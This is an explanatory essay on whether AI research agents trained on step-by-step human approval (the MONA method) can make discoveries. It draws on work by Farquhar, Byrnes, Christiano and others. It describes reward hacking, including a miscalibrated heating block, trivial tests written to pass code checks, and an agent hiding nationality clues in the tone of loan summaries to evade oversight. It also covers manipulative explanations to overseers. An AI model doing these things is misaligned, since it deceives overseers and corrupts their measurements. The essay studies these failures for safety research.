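# Can novel scientific discovery proceed through research steps that humans approve one at a time?

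## What it means to approve research step by step

Scientific research is a long series of choices about which experiment to run, which result to follow up and when to give up. In step-by-step approval, a competent judge assesses each choice before anyone knows where it leads, and the work follows the lines that the judge finds worthwhile. Doctoral supervisors and grant panels practise versions of this. Since the 2010s, researchers have also proposed it as a way to make AI agents safer. An AI agent is a program that carries out a long task by taking one action after another. If an agent takes, or learns to take, only the steps that a human finds sensible in advance, it should be less likely to end up pursuing a plan that no human understands.

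Critics object that requiring approval for each step would rule out breakthrough science, which they think needs long chains of exploratory choices whose value shows only at the end. Defenders reply that research breaks down into steps that a competent judge can approve, and that this happens in laboratories every day. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly about words, because "approval" can mean several practices and "discovery" can mean very different kinds of achievement.

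### A project in six steps

Imagine a small laboratory that makes an enzyme, a protein that speeds up a chemical reaction. Ordinary batches stop working at about 65 °C. One old batch still works at 70 °C, and the head of the laboratory wants to know why. She gives the problem to an AI agent that plans experiments and a technician who carries them out.

1. Repeat the heat test on the odd batch and three ordinary ones. The effect is real.
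2. Compare the protein in the odd batch with the protein in the others, in case of a mutation. There is no difference.
3. Measure the salts and metals in each batch. The odd one contains slightly more calcium.
4. Add calcium to an ordinary batch and heat it. It fails at the usual temperature.
5. Freeze and thaw an ordinary batch twenty times, then heat it. It survives.
6. Look at the surviving protein under an electron microscope. It has formed small clumps that hold their shape in the heat. The freezer that held the odd batch, it emerges, had a faulty thermostat.

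Each item on the list is a research step, meaning one unit of work that a judge considers as a whole. A step could be larger. "Find out whether the liquid explains the effect" would combine the third and fourth steps, and a month's plan could include all six. For AI agents, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in the Google DeepMind paper *MONA*, end a step when the agent receives a reward or some response from its surroundings that it can act on. They advise designers to make each step no larger than the overseer can evaluate accurately. The overseer is whoever judges the proposed step, which in this example is the head of the laboratory but could be a panel or a trusted computer system.

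Most of the six steps are exploratory: the laboratory takes them to find something out, and nobody can confidently predict the result. The head can still judge a step's promise, meaning how worthwhile it is to pursue given what she knows before the result comes in. This judgement is foresight approval. Outcome feedback comes later and rewards or corrects steps according to what they led to.

The two kinds of approval differ sharply on the fifth step. In hindsight it deserves most of the credit, because it solved the problem. Beforehand it looks like a poor idea, because repeated freezing usually ruins enzymes and the head would probably lose a week of bench time and a sample. Foresight approval leaves out only the consequences of the step being judged, so the head still knows how the first four steps turned out, and the failure of the calcium test may make her more willing to try something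 odd.

### Training, permission and review

The head can put her judgement to three uses, and all three go by the name of approval.

She can train the agent by rating the promise of each step it proposes. The training procedure makes the agent propose more of the kinds of steps she rates highly and fewer of the kinds she rates poorly. In the pure case, her ratings are the only training signal. She gives them during training, and afterwards the agent may work for months without asking her anything.

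She can instead require that the technician do nothing until she agrees. This rule doesn't restrict where the agent gets its ideas, and it may well have learned from the outcomes of thousands of earlier projects. Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI alignment (the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend), described the difficulty of this position on the podcast 80,000 Hours. In his example, an AI proposes a design for a particle accelerator and supports it with a physical argument that its human overseer cannot follow. The human can approve the design and see what happens, or refuse, but a policy of refusing rules out many things the AI could do.

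Or she can review the work once it is finished, as a journal referee does. If her verdicts are then used to train the agent, they are outcome feedback.

Whether this arrangement can produce new discoveries depends on whether the head reviews steps after they happen or gives permission beforehand. Review hardly restricts discovery, because the odd step has already happened when she sees it, but for the same reason it gives little protection against a harmful step. Permission restricts discovery to the extent that overseers refuse good steps that look strange. They need not expect a step to work in order to approve it. The head may think freezing and thawing is unlikely to work and still agree to it, because it takes only a week and she has run out of better ideas.

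Training on approval is stricter, because a proposal has to score higher than its rivals, and a grudging yes earns a low mark. An agent that has learned from outcomes may find that rough treatment of proteins sometimes works. It may then propose the fifth step, and the head, who would never have thought of it, may shrug and allow it. An agent that learns only from her marks gets a poor one each time it proposes the step, until it stops proposing it. After that, nobody refuses the experiment because nobody hears of it, and the laboratory has no list of rejected proposals to return to.

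Combining outcome training with permission has a weakness. An agent trained to get results needs the head's consent to reach its reward, so it may learn to write proposals that win consent whatever their merits. The wish to avoid this kind of learning led to training on approval.

### The MONA objective

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts and receives a numerical reward, and training makes rewarded behaviour more likely. A persistent problem with this method is reward hacking, in which the agent gets a high reward in a way its designers would not want if they understood it.

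Suppose a laboratory rewards its agent for every sample that survives at 70 °C. The agent recalibrates the heating block to read ten degrees too high. This earns nothing at the time, but every later sample survives because it is at only 60 °C when the block reads 70 °C. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits the early step with the later rewards, so the agent becomes more likely to recalibrate. Farquhar and colleagues call this a multi-step reward hack, meaning that the high score requires at least two steps together. Such hacks are hard to catch because the early step can look harmless and can corrupt the measurements the overseer relies on.

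Their remedy changes what counts when a step is reinforced. In ordinary reinforcement learning the agent in situation $s_i$ learns to choose the action $a_i$ that maximises

$$r(s_i,a_i)+\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{j=i+1}^{T}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r(s_j,a_j)\right].$$

The first term is the reward for the present step. The second is the expected total of all rewards from the next step to the last one, $T$, where $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, can make distant rewards count for less. The recalibrated heater owes its appeal entirely to the second term. MONA, short for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, drops that term and puts the overseer's judgement in its place. The agent learns to maximise

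$$r^{I}(s_i,a_i)+r^{A}(s_i,a_i),$$

where $r^{I}$ is the immediate reward for the step and $r^{A}$ is the approval, the overseer's estimate of how much the step improves the prospects of the rest of the project. The training is myopic, since each step is rewarded only for itself and later results never reinforce earlier steps. The number of later steps whose rewards count, the optimisation horizon, runs to the end of the project in ordinary reinforcement learning and is zero in MONA. (Farquhar and colleagues include the present step in the count and so write 1.) Whatever foresight the agent acquires from the training has to come through $r^{A}$.

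An example with invented numbers illustrates how this affects the fifth step. Every step loses one point for bench time and the answer earns 20 points, ignoring discounting and the penalties for later steps. The agent can either test another metal, magnesium, or freeze and thaw the sample. Over many comparable projects, testing another metal would lead to the answer 2 per cent of the time and rough treatment 30 per cent. Ordinary reinforcement learning, given enough projects to learn those rates, values magnesium at −1 + 0.4 = −0.6 and freezing at −1 + 6 = 5. But the head puts the chances at 5 per cent for magnesium and 1 per cent for freezing. Under MONA, magnesium therefore scores −1 + 1 = 0 and freezing scores −1 + 0.2 = −0.8, so the agent learns to test magnesium.

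She did not need accurate odds to avoid this. If she had given freezing 6 per cent, still far too low, it would have come out ahead at 0.2. When costs are equal, only the order of the options matters. The kind of mistake also matters, because training averages out random errors in her marks but not systematic ones. If she marks down every proposal to mistreat a protein, more training on her marks only teaches the agent to make the same error.

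Farquhar and colleagues prove that MONA learns to act optimally if the approval for each step equals the true expected value of continuing optimally after it. If the approval instead equals the true expected value of letting a particular expert continue, the agent does at least as well as that expert and can do better. So the formula does not itself rule out discovery, and an agent may outdo its overseer. But both proofs assume accurate ratings, and the dispute is about whether a human can rate an exploratory step accurately.

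In 2025, David Lindner, one of the paper's authors, gave Daniel Filan, host of the podcast AXRP, a practical reason for optimism. Lindner finds it much easier to evaluate a research proposal than to come up with one, and he often tells a student that an idea is great when he would not have had it himself. A research agent trained in this way might work for an hour and then be marked on whether its approach is good, whereas the usual method would let it work for a day and mark the result. If judging is much easier than inventing, approval can train an agent to propose ideas well beyond what its overseer could invent. The fifth step of the enzyme project does not fit this view well, because the head sees the idea and still rates it badly.

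Approval must not depend on what the step actually led to. If the head waits for the heat test before she gives her mark, the outcome can influence her approval, and Farquhar and colleagues saw reward hacking return in an experiment that built approval from simulated outcomes. This restriction also limits the method's usefulness for science. The recalibrated heater and the frozen enzyme both prove useful later, in a way the head did not foresee, and myopic training gives neither step credit for that. Farquhar and colleagues accept this limitation. Their agents will not learn strategies that humans cannot understand, whether harmful or excellent, and the researchers doubt that MONA could have found Move 37, a move by the Go program AlphaGo that baffled expert players. They recommend the method for future systems with strongly superhuman abilities and think it is probably unnecessary for current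 ones. They do not claim that it makes odd proposals impossible. MONA removes only one incentive, and a language model also brings habits from its earlier training on text.

An agent trained this way differs from a junior scientist with a strict supervisor, as Steven Byrnes pointed out in *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"* (2023). He asks the reader to imagine writing each email in the sincere belief that the world will end just before it is sent, and that their boss will then send them to heaven or hell based on how sensible the email looked. The writer would have no reason to care about the email's consequences, except those the boss foresees. Real employees, even lazy or indifferent ones, care at least a little about next week's meeting and what the recipient will do. This difference weakens the defenders' appeal to laboratories. A postdoctoral researcher who persuades a sceptical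 lab head to allow twenty freezing cycles has learned from outcomes throughout her career. Her success is good evidence that discovery is possible when researchers need permission, but much weaker evidence about an agent that has learned only from approval.

### Where the idea came from

Christiano proposed agents of this kind in 2014, in an essay titled *Approval directed agents* on the wiki Arbital. He imagines a human, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano noted that Arthur's decisions are limited by the weaker of the two, because Arthur acts only on what looks good to both of them. In chess, Arthur would play the moves that Hugh thinks are good, even when they are not.

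Christiano thought the limit was looser than it sounds because Arthur only predicts Hugh's rating. The imagined Hugh can spend far longer on a decision than the real one could, with powerful computers and many assistants. He can also rate very small choices, such as which lines of play a chess program should examine, and a system that makes billions of well-judged small choices may become much smarter than its judge. Arthur could even help to build a better overseer for his successor. Christiano also gives the imagined Hugh the benefit of hindsight, which MONA forbids. This difference matters because a Hugh who knew how the experiment ended would give the frozen enzyme full marks. Christiano listed among his three biggest concerns whether an approval-directed agent would generally be as useful as one that pursues a goal, or would need an extremely powerful overseer, but he was "cautiously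 optimistic".

In 2022 the research organisation Ought applied similar thinking to research in *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*. Ought defines a process-based system as one in which humans can understand how the task is divided and directly supervise the steps of reasoning, while an outcome-based system learns from final results. People already trust some work because of its process. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, as there was no record of similar telescopes to go by. Ought gave the example of a literature review on iron supplements, in which the steps are to clarify the question, search for studies, check each for relevance and bias, discard those that fail, combine the rest, and loosen the question if no studies remain.

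Ought argued partly from safety, because capable systems will learn to game any measure of outcomes. It also argued from usefulness. Outcome data are expensive or impossible to collect for forecasts over decades, policy and research on AI alignment, so a system that learns only from outcomes has almost nothing to learn from. This counts against the critics, who assume that the final result arrives in time to teach the agent something. Ought conceded that training on the final result almost always does better by any single measure, and that such systems had overtaken more structured ones in computer vision and language processing. People also already know a good procedure for Ought's literature review, but they did not have one for the enzyme project.

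The idea reached Google DeepMind through Christiano and colleagues who had discussed it with him, and its names changed along the way. "Process supervision" once meant something close to MONA. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) uses the term for feedback on each step of a chain of reasoning, and Lindner told Filan that people now typically use it to mean rewarding individual steps while still training the system to maximise the sum of those rewards. A system trained this way is not myopic, so it can learn to recalibrate the heater as long as each step also looks acceptable.

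### Three grades of discovery

"Novel discovery" needs the same care as "approval", because kinds of discovery differ in how much they demand of an overseer.

The lowest grade of novelty is a new answer to a stated question. The laboratory asked why one batch survives the heat, and the answer is that repeated freezing makes the protein clump. Nobody knew this before, but the head of the laboratory knew what an answer would look like and could judge each proposed step against the question. The overseer's difficulty is recognising when an unlikely step could lead to an answer.

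Now suppose that, during the microscope work, the technician unexpectedly notices that the clumps have stripped the dye from a plastic tube, which the enzyme has never been known to do. The head had approved the microscope work for another reason, so the need for approval did not prevent the observation. Approval matters at the next step, when the agent proposes to drop the heat problem and pursue the dye. She can see the stained tube and the clean one, and foresight approval lets her consider them, but she must be willing to rate highly a step that does nothing for the project she set up.

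The highest grade is a new concept that changes which questions researchers ask. Biochemists in this imagined world have always treated protein clumping as damage and asked how to prevent it. Someone now proposes that clumping is a functional state, and the field begins to ask what each protein does when it clumps. The head learned to recognize promising experiments under the old questions, so the first experiments under the new ones look to the head like studies of spoiled samples.

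Byrnes gave an extreme case of this difficulty in 2026, in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*. An AI working on futuristic nanotechnology considers exploring "metastable covalent plasma flux resonances", a phrase Byrnes made up. The current human overseer doesn't know what the words mean, so she cannot rate the plan. Real concepts usually grow out of older ones over many experiments, and an overseer who has followed the work may learn the vocabulary along the way. Judging how much of a new concept she must understand for her ratings to be better than guesses is harder than judging whether she would have permitted twenty freezing cycles.

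## The argument that breakthroughs lie beyond approval

Critics of step-by-step approval usually make their case in pieces, in the course of arguing about something else. Put together, it runs like this:

1. A breakthrough needs a long chain of exploratory choices.
2. The value of an early choice shows only at the end of the chain.
3. So no overseer can tell at the time which early choices are good.
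4. An agent guided only by approval makes just the choices its overseer can see to be good.
5. So it will not reach the breakthrough.

Steven Byrnes argues that overseers cannot recognise good steps. He goes further than the fifth line by doubting that the agent could manage even ordinary engineering. Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI, gives a reason to believe the first line. MONA's designers accept that their agents will miss some excellent strategies but still expect them to outperform humans.

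### What the overseer cannot see

In *Thoughts on "Process-Based Supervision"*, Byrnes says this kind of supervision has an alignment tax, which is the gap between what a company that insists on it would achieve and what a company that lets its engineers build the most powerful AI they can would achieve. He describes the tax as "potentially infinite", meaning that the supervised AI might achieve nothing of significance. He assumes the training works exactly as intended, so the agent cares only about how its next proposal will look.

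Byrnes's first worry is that the overseer will lack context. Suppose an agent designing an aeroplane proposes to email the bolt supplier and ask at what temperature the factory tempers its steel. The question may be vital, but an overseer who has not followed the design cannot know that without learning a good deal of metallurgy and most of the project. Even if she could confirm the email's value by looking hard, that would not be enough. The agent has no interest in the aeroplane, so it has only her ratings to distinguish the useful proposal from a thousand, or a million, that look much like it. Byrnes expects the project to go worse than if she had done it herself, unless her checks come close to redoing the work.

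That standard is right for an agent trained until its proposals get the highest marks she can give, because such an agent will find whichever proposal impresses her most. It is too strict when training stops earlier. She is then comparing a handful of proposals that draw on what the agent already knows about engineering, and her marks only need to favour the better ones on average.

Mistakes also need not accumulate, as Rohin Shah, the senior author of the MONA paper, argued in a discussion beneath a post about the method by Farquhar and colleagues. An inattentive overseer might approve a click on a restaurant's "Menu" link when the agent should be booking a table. But she can see what has happened so far, so she will next approve going back, and then the right link. Shah expects such an agent to be somewhat inefficient but not useless. For this kind of work, he would even let the overseer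 see the immediate result of each click before scoring it. However, this mistake is easy to catch because its result is visible at once, whereas a badly chosen bolt may hold for years before it fails.

Byrnes's second worry is about exploration. An agent working on laser sensors for cars asks to buy the American laser safety standard for $225, saying it is unsure how to calculate a legal limit. The overseer can judge whether she would be unsure in its place, but she cannot tell whether the agent is. It may already know the answer and have learned that such requests score well. She therefore rewards steps that appear to clear up the agent's confusion, whether or not they do.

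This problem is worst when only the agent lacks the knowledge. Often, though, nobody knows what an experiment would reveal, and an overseer can judge that without looking inside the agent. When the enzyme laboratory's agent proposes to measure the calcium in the odd batch, the head knows that no one has measured it. The difficulty returns if the agent has formed a hunch over months of work and wants an experiment just to test it, since the head then sees an odd request and cannot tell what question it would answer.

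Byrnes assumes that advanced AI will learn a model of the world, plan with it, and learn from reward which plans to value, an approach called actor-critic model-based reinforcement learning. He puts the learning that a human brain does over a lifetime in the same broad category. He warns that his conclusions may not apply to large language models, and says that the tax on the AI systems of 2023 might have been zero or negative. He also worries that there are good counter-arguments he did not try hard enough to find.

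The caveat matters because the agents that now do research are mostly built on language models. These models have already learned from text how scientists plan, doubt and pursue odd results, and the people who wrote that text had learned from outcomes. Training on approval adjusts these habits, so "guided only by approval" is a poor description of such an agent, at least until the training becomes very heavy. Holden Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk who introduced Byrnes to the idea, never asked for an agent that cares only about approval. In his reply to Byrnes, he only hopes that unintended behaviour may not appear if training never specifically reinforces it.

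### The plan the boss handed over

In late 2022 Karnofsky and Soares argued about a related question, whether an AI that can do important research would be dangerous. Karnofsky wrote up the exchange, in a text Soares reviewed, as *Discussion with Nate Soares on a key alignment difficulty* (2023). They imagined a language model about a thousand times the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, which then receives about ten rounds of reinforcement learning to make it act exactly like a particular alignment researcher, Alice. Soares's view of what research involves bears on the argument, although nobody approves the imagined agent's steps.

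Alice studies the individual units, or neurons, of an artificial neural network to work out what each one does. After seeing her analyse ten neurons, an AI could learn to do the same for a thousand. Soares thinks the research that matters starts afterwards, when Alice has all her observations and can no longer rely on "the plan my boss handed me". She makes progress through habits that are useful for almost any goal, such as building a picture of the whole problem, acquiring knowledge before she has a use for it, and finding and removing obstacles. She also asks what she is really trying to achieve, and the answer may change her aims. An imitator without these habits would wander aimlessly, perhaps decoding the first neuron again or writing at length about what it had done. Soares was about 85 per cent confident that an AI would need such habits, and that they would make it dangerous well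 before it had reliably learned to avoid terrible actions.

Karnofsky, by contrast, thinks that an AI could be "dumb in many ways" and not especially reflective and still do alignment research of any quality. He allowed that someone who had thought about the question in more detail might reach 70 per cent confidence in Soares's view. He proposed that Soares should reconsider if an AI trained by roughly the methods of the time, and still silly in many respects, became the top contributor to a paper comparable to the lower end of a list of respected alignment work. Soares doubted that they would agree about which papers counted. A later reviewer, commenting on the exchange, thought the dispute over reflection was mostly "a battle of intuitions", but leaned towards Soares based on their own experience of research.

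Even if Soares is right about research, an overseer could approve many of the habits he describes. Suppose Alice's imitator reports that it has decoded every neuron but does not know how they fit together, and asks for a week to rethink the approach. A sensible lab head may well agree, although neither of them knows where the week will lead.

Judging the week's results is harder. A commenter on the exchange described spending several weeks trying to prove that a mathematical object had to take a certain form, becoming convinced that it did not, and then having to decide what to do next. The commenter reads Soares as saying that progress depends above all on noticing that a model is wrong and abandoning it, but thinks the slow part is finding useful, correct pieces of a model among exponentially many possibilities. If Soares is right about this, approval has a fair chance of working, because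 an agent can show its overseer a refutation and she can reward it for changing course, provided she can abandon the old model too. If the commenter is right, success depends almost entirely on how well she ranks candidate ideas that nobody has tried.

### Move 37

The critics' favourite example is move 37 in the second game of Go that DeepMind's program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016. Human players would not have chosen it. Byrnes uses it to illustrate good actions taken for reasons that humans cannot follow. Farquhar and colleagues write that the move looked like a blunder at first and that players understood its brilliance only after the game. They concede that it would be "difficult, if not impossible" to achieve with MONA, because the foresight behind it surprised people.

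Daniel Filan, who follows computer Go closely, questioned the example when he interviewed MONA author David Lindner. Lee was away from the board when AlphaGo played the move. In the video, he returns and thinks hard, with no sign that he considers it a mistake. The commentators called the move unusual but seemed to understand the idea once they saw it. Filan guessed that a strong amateur would have rated the move poorly and that a top professional of the time might have rated it well. Lindner thought a single expert would probably rate it poorly, but found it plausible that a team debating it at length could have approved it.

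Filan also admitted that the experts did not think Move 37 was clearly the best move. A professional who found it strange but playable could have permitted it. However, training on her approval would have taught AlphaGo to play it only if she preferred it to the conventional moves.

Other discoveries by Go programs fit the critics' argument better. Filan described opening moves that looked bad even on reflection, until the player worked through about ten further moves, in a game that typically lasts 200. An overseer who could look ten moves ahead would approve some of these. She would have to work out those moves herself, because if the program played them out for her, its results would start to influence her approvals.

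Go is also unusually well suited to learning from outcomes, because games end quickly, the rules determine exactly who won, and a program can play an enormous number of games. Farquhar and colleagues stress that Move 37 was good because the reward in Go is perfectly specified. When the measure of success may be faulty, as in a laboratory whose heating block may be out of calibration, a strategy that nobody understands may be brilliant or may exploit the fault. Farquhar and colleagues think humans cannot in general tell which.

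Filan suggested an experiment to measure how much playing strength a Go program loses when it is trained on approval. A researcher would take a program about as good as a strong amateur, use its evaluations as the approval signal, and train a new program myopically to see how much better than the first program it became. Lindner liked the proposal. He expected that some exceptional moves would remain out of reach but that the new program could become significantly superhuman, because people evaluate moves much better than they invent them. Neither of them cited a result to support this prediction.

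### Unproven and unpromising

The weakest step in the five-line argument is from the second line to the third. Even if the value of an early choice shows only at the end, people may still be able to estimate it beforehand. Suppose a laboratory has ten possible first experiments, exactly one of which leads to a discovery, and nobody knows which. If the head correctly judges five of them to be hopeless, without proof, and chooses at random among the rest, her chance of picking the right one rises from 10 to 20 per cent.

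As in the choice between magnesium and freezing, she needs to know the odds only well enough to rank the options. A discovery is "not yet proven" when nobody knows whether it will happen, and "not yet promising" when she thinks it unlikely.

If the overseer's estimates follow the real odds even loosely, approval steers the agent towards discovery. If they have nothing to do with the real odds, the agent is in effect choosing at random, which is a poor way to do research but sometimes works. Approval makes the breakthrough less likely than random choice would only if she regularly gives her lowest marks to the choices that matter, though over a long chain even a slight bias of this kind can be ruinous. The critics therefore need a stronger claim than their third line, namely that overseers make a systematic error about the early steps of breakthroughs.

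They suggest what that error could be. Some discoveries depend on a stepping stone, an intermediate result that does not resemble the discovery it leads to. An overseer who judges each step by how closely its likely result resembles the goal will always reject stepping stones, however competent she is in other respects. The five lines give no evidence about whether real overseers judge this way.

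### What the overseer can come to see

The fourth line, that the agent makes only the choices its overseer can see to be good, is close to what MONA's designers intend. They compare the strategies humans can evaluate to ground lit by a spotlight. Other methods try to widen the beam, while MONA tries to give the agent no reason to leave the lit area. How much this rules out depends on what an overseer "can see".

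Farquhar and colleagues distinguish two easily confused ways of approving a step. The overseer can ask whether the step would help her finish the project herself. This is very safe, but it limits the agent to plans she could carry out. Or she can ask how useful the step is if the agent will carry on from there. The researchers expect the second to be the right choice in many cases, since people find it easier to evaluate a plan than to devise and execute one. If the enzyme agent asks to map the structure of the protein clumps by a technique the head has never mastered, the step is useless to her but may be promising with the agent continuing the work.

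An overseer can also approve a strange idea that she would not have had herself, if the agent explains it to her. Farquhar and colleagues let the agent make its case before the overseer gives her mark, and they expect some agents to come up with novel strategies and explain to humans why they would work. In the enzyme project, the head gave the freezing experiment a 1 per cent chance, and would have ranked it first at 6 per cent. A reference to a related protein that forms harmless clumps when frozen might have raised her estimate that far, and she could have looked it up.

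But the agent is rewarded when its explanation persuades the overseer, whether or not it is true. Byrnes expects explanations to become more elaborate under training, then manipulative, and finally to become disinformation wherever the overseer cannot check them. Farquhar and colleagues also accept that letting the agent explain makes it more likely to cheat within a single step. So explanations help the overseer judge a step roughly to the extent that she can verify them, which is much easier when the evidence is a published measurement than when it is the agent's own intuition.

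The agent's thinking before each proposal is also less restricted than the fourth line implies. Byrnes notes that the method permits hours of brainstorming that no human can follow, as long as the agent cannot act on the world while it thinks. He argues, as a safety warning, that training on approval would encourage the agent to plan, set itself subgoals and invent new strategies in that time, because better thinking produces better proposals. So on his account the agent could be very inventive, and approval would rule out only the inventions it could not make look good.

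### The agent that would do better

The argument also needs a premise that the five lines leave out. Ruling out approval matters only if some other agent would do better, even though that agent cannot foresee the end of the chain either. The usual candidate is an agent trained on outcomes.

If nobody can tell at the time which early choices are good, the agent trained on outcomes cannot tell either. It can try things at random or rely on a sense of promise learned from earlier projects that reached an end, but it cannot have learned from the outcome of a breakthrough that has not happened yet. The critics' case therefore depends on the claim that a machine trained on the results of many projects would judge promise better than a human expert does. Go programs clearly did so in Go, but scientific projects reach an end less often than Go games do, and their results are less clear.

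In another essay, *Success without dignity* (2023), Karnofsky wrote that training on outcomes seemed more "powerful" in the abstract and would probably play a large part in building the most capable systems. But he also called training on the outcomes of long episodes unwieldy and noted that the best AI systems had not had much of it. That observation was out of date by 2025, when Lindner told Filan that researchers had become better at this kind of training and had much better agents to start from.

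The MONA experiments directly compare the two kinds of agent on a small scale. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. A second model rated the tests for correctness but was not instructed to check whether they covered the whole problem. The agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning learned to write trivial tests. Lindner gives the example of a test that expects zero for an empty list, followed by code that always returns zero. This agent received a higher measured reward than the agent trained with MONA on the same ratings, but the MONA agent's code did better on a separate set of thorough tests.

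Lindner told Filan that the rating model was instructed to look only at correctness but probably also had some preference for more comprehensive tests. He thought this was the main reason the MONA agent did not write trivial ones. The team did not try a version that rewarded correctness alone. The judge's unstated preference seems to have guided the agent, much as a supervisor's might.

Another experiment supports the critics. A language model summarised loan applications without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then decided on each loan from its own summary. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, while the applicant's cash flow agreed with it 70 per cent of the time. The agent trained on outcomes learned to hide clues to nationality in the tone of its summaries and scored higher than anyone could without that information. The MONA agent scored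 about as well as cash flow allows. Outcome training had found a way to use a real pattern in the data that the overseer could not see. The designers had forbidden the use of this pattern, but the same process might find a permitted one. Both tasks had only two steps, and the researchers built them to provoke cheating, so the results show that either agent can do better but not which would do better in a laboratory.

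### What human discoverers have

Human discoverers do not foresee where a chain of research steps will end. They do have experience of how their own past projects turned out, which a language model has only second-hand, and some freedom to try things that nobody has approved, though the amount varies between laboratories. They also care what happens next, as Byrnes noted even lazy employees do, and this changes how they deal with an overseer.

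Suppose a postdoctoral researcher in the enzyme laboratory suspects that the freezer is at fault. She expects the head to dismiss the idea, so she spends an afternoon collecting the temperature logs and brings them to the next meeting. The afternoon's work produced nothing by itself, and she did it to change the head's mind later.

MONA training gives an agent no incentive to do this. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way, when it chooses a step, has no incentive to control later situations or later marks. This helps if the agent might otherwise tamper with the heating block or make its overseer more lenient, but it equally means the agent has no incentive to persuade the overseer honestly over several steps. The agent will collect the logs only if the head already thinks, before seeing them, that they are worth collecting. If it expects a proposal to test magnesium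 to score higher today, it will propose magnesium, even if it suspects the freezer, as the postdoctoral researcher does.

Requiring permission does not have this effect by itself. An agent that has learned from outcomes and needs the head's consent values getting approval next week. That gives it a reason to fetch the logs, but also a reason to leave out any that count against its idea.

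## Long chains whose value shows only at the end

The critics' argument works only if overseers systematically misjudge the early steps of breakthroughs. Random mistakes would not be enough, as a chain short enough to work out by hand shows.

### Six choices with ten options each

Suppose a discovery takes six choices in a row. Each has ten options, only one of them right, and the laboratory learns only after the sixth whether the whole sequence was correct. A single wrong choice makes the project fail, and the failure doesn't show which choices were wrong. There are $10^6$ possible sequences, so a laboratory that tries them blindly, without repeating any, needs about half a million projects on average and a million at worst.

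If an overseer always recognises the right option, the agent can propose options for each choice in turn until she accepts one. This takes at most ten proposals per choice, or sixty in total, and only one project.

A real overseer makes mistakes. If she picks the right option 90 per cent of the time, and her mistakes are independent, she makes all six choices correctly in one attempt with probability $0.9^6$, or about 53 per cent. If she is right half the time, she succeeds on average once in 64 attempts. An overseer who is right 20 per cent of the time, twice as often as someone guessing, succeeds 64 times as often as the guesser.

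| How the overseer chooses | Chance that one project succeeds | Average number of projects needed |
|---|---|---|
| Always right | Certain | 1 |
| Right 90% of the time | 53% | 1.9 |
| Right half the time | 1 in 64 | 64 |
| Right 20% of the time | 1 in 15,625 | 15,625 |
| Guesses, and may repeat herself | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
| Right at five steps, always wrong at one | None | Never succeeds |

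An overseer who is right at five steps out of six is a much better judge on average than one who is right half the time. But if she always rejects the right option at one step, perhaps because it looks like damage to the sample, she never reaches the discovery, while blind search eventually does. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to whether research that needs approval at each step can complete a long chain of steps.

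The harm comes from her always rejecting the option she dislikes. If she accepted it once in a hundred times, one project in a hundred would succeed. The laboratory could also let the agent ignore her at one step in ten and choose at random. The agent would then take the right option 1 per cent of the time at the blocked step and 91 per cent of the time at each other step, so about one project in 160 would succeed. This would be somewhat less safe, since the overseer is there to prevent unapproved steps.

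Training an agent on her marks can remove her scattered mistakes, but it can also turn a mild preference for a wrong option into a systematic error. Suppose she picks the right option half the time and spreads her mistakes evenly over the nine wrong ones. She then picks each wrong option less than 6 per cent of the time, so an agent trained on enough of her marks learns the right option at every step and completes the chain every time. Now suppose that at one step she picks the right option 40 per cent of the time and one tempting wrong option 60 per cent of the time. A laboratory that follows her choice on the day gets past that step in four projects out of ten, but an agent trained until it always proposes her favourite never does. Training also needs many marks on comparable choices, and a laboratory doing something for the first time may have none.

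Approval is easier in most research than in this example, because several options may work and a failed test often shows the overseer that the last choice was wrong, as the calcium test did in the enzyme project. Partial results also help an agent that learns from outcomes.

### What final results can teach

Blind search is the worst way to use final results. An agent trained on outcomes would instead learn from records of past projects, and the question is how much it loses by seeing only how each project ended.

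Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, compared two sets of records of the same kind of task. One gives the true reward for every step, and the other gives only the total for each project. A learner with only the totals can look for step rewards that add up to them as closely as possible, then use these estimates as if they were the real ones. For any policy $\pi$, meaning a rule for choosing steps, Jia and colleagues prove that with high probability

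$$|J_{\hat r}(\pi)-J(\pi)|\;\lesssim\;H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal R|/\delta)}{n}}.$$

$J(\pi)$ is the policy's actual average total reward, and $J_{\hat r}(\pi)$ is the average predicted from the estimated step rewards. $H$ is the number of steps, $n$ the number of recorded projects, $|\mathcal R|$ the number of candidate reward functions the learner considers, and $\delta$ the chance that the guarantee fails. The sign $\lesssim$ leaves out a constant. $C$, which measures coverage, is the largest factor by which the policy takes any step, in any situation, more often than the recorded projects did. If a good policy always takes a step that only one in twenty recorded projects took, $C$ is at least 20.

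For a fixed $C$, the number of projects needed for a given accuracy grows with the cube of the number of steps, so a chain twice as long needs about eight times as many projects. Blind search in the six-choice example needs a million times as many when the chain doubles. In this sense, learning from outcomes is statistically no harder than learning from step rewards, up to polynomial factors in the number of steps.

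This is surprising because the learner might overrate one step, underrate the next, and still match every total. Jia and colleagues rule this out by assuming that what happens after a situation depends only on the situation, not on how the project got there. Many projects reach and leave the same situation by different routes. Wrong step rewards would have to cancel out on every combination of routes in and out, so they would make some of the totals wrong.

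The theorem therefore depends on $C$ being small. In the six-choice example, $C$ becomes small if the final result is a score from 0 to 6 that counts the right choices, and earlier choices do not affect which option is right later. There are still a million sequences, but each option at each step appears in a tenth of randomly chosen projects, so $C$ is 10. The laboratory could even find the best sequence without statistics, in at most 55 projects, by running one project and then changing one choice at a time and watching the score.

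The original example doesn't meet the condition. Whether the right option at the sixth step pays off depends on all five earlier choices, so the "situation" at that step has to include the whole history. A random project makes all six right choices once in a million times, while the best policy makes them every time. So $C$ is a million, and the theorem guarantees nothing better than blind search. Jia and colleagues point out the same problem for language models that choose each word based on all the previous words, because the last situation then contains the entire sequence.

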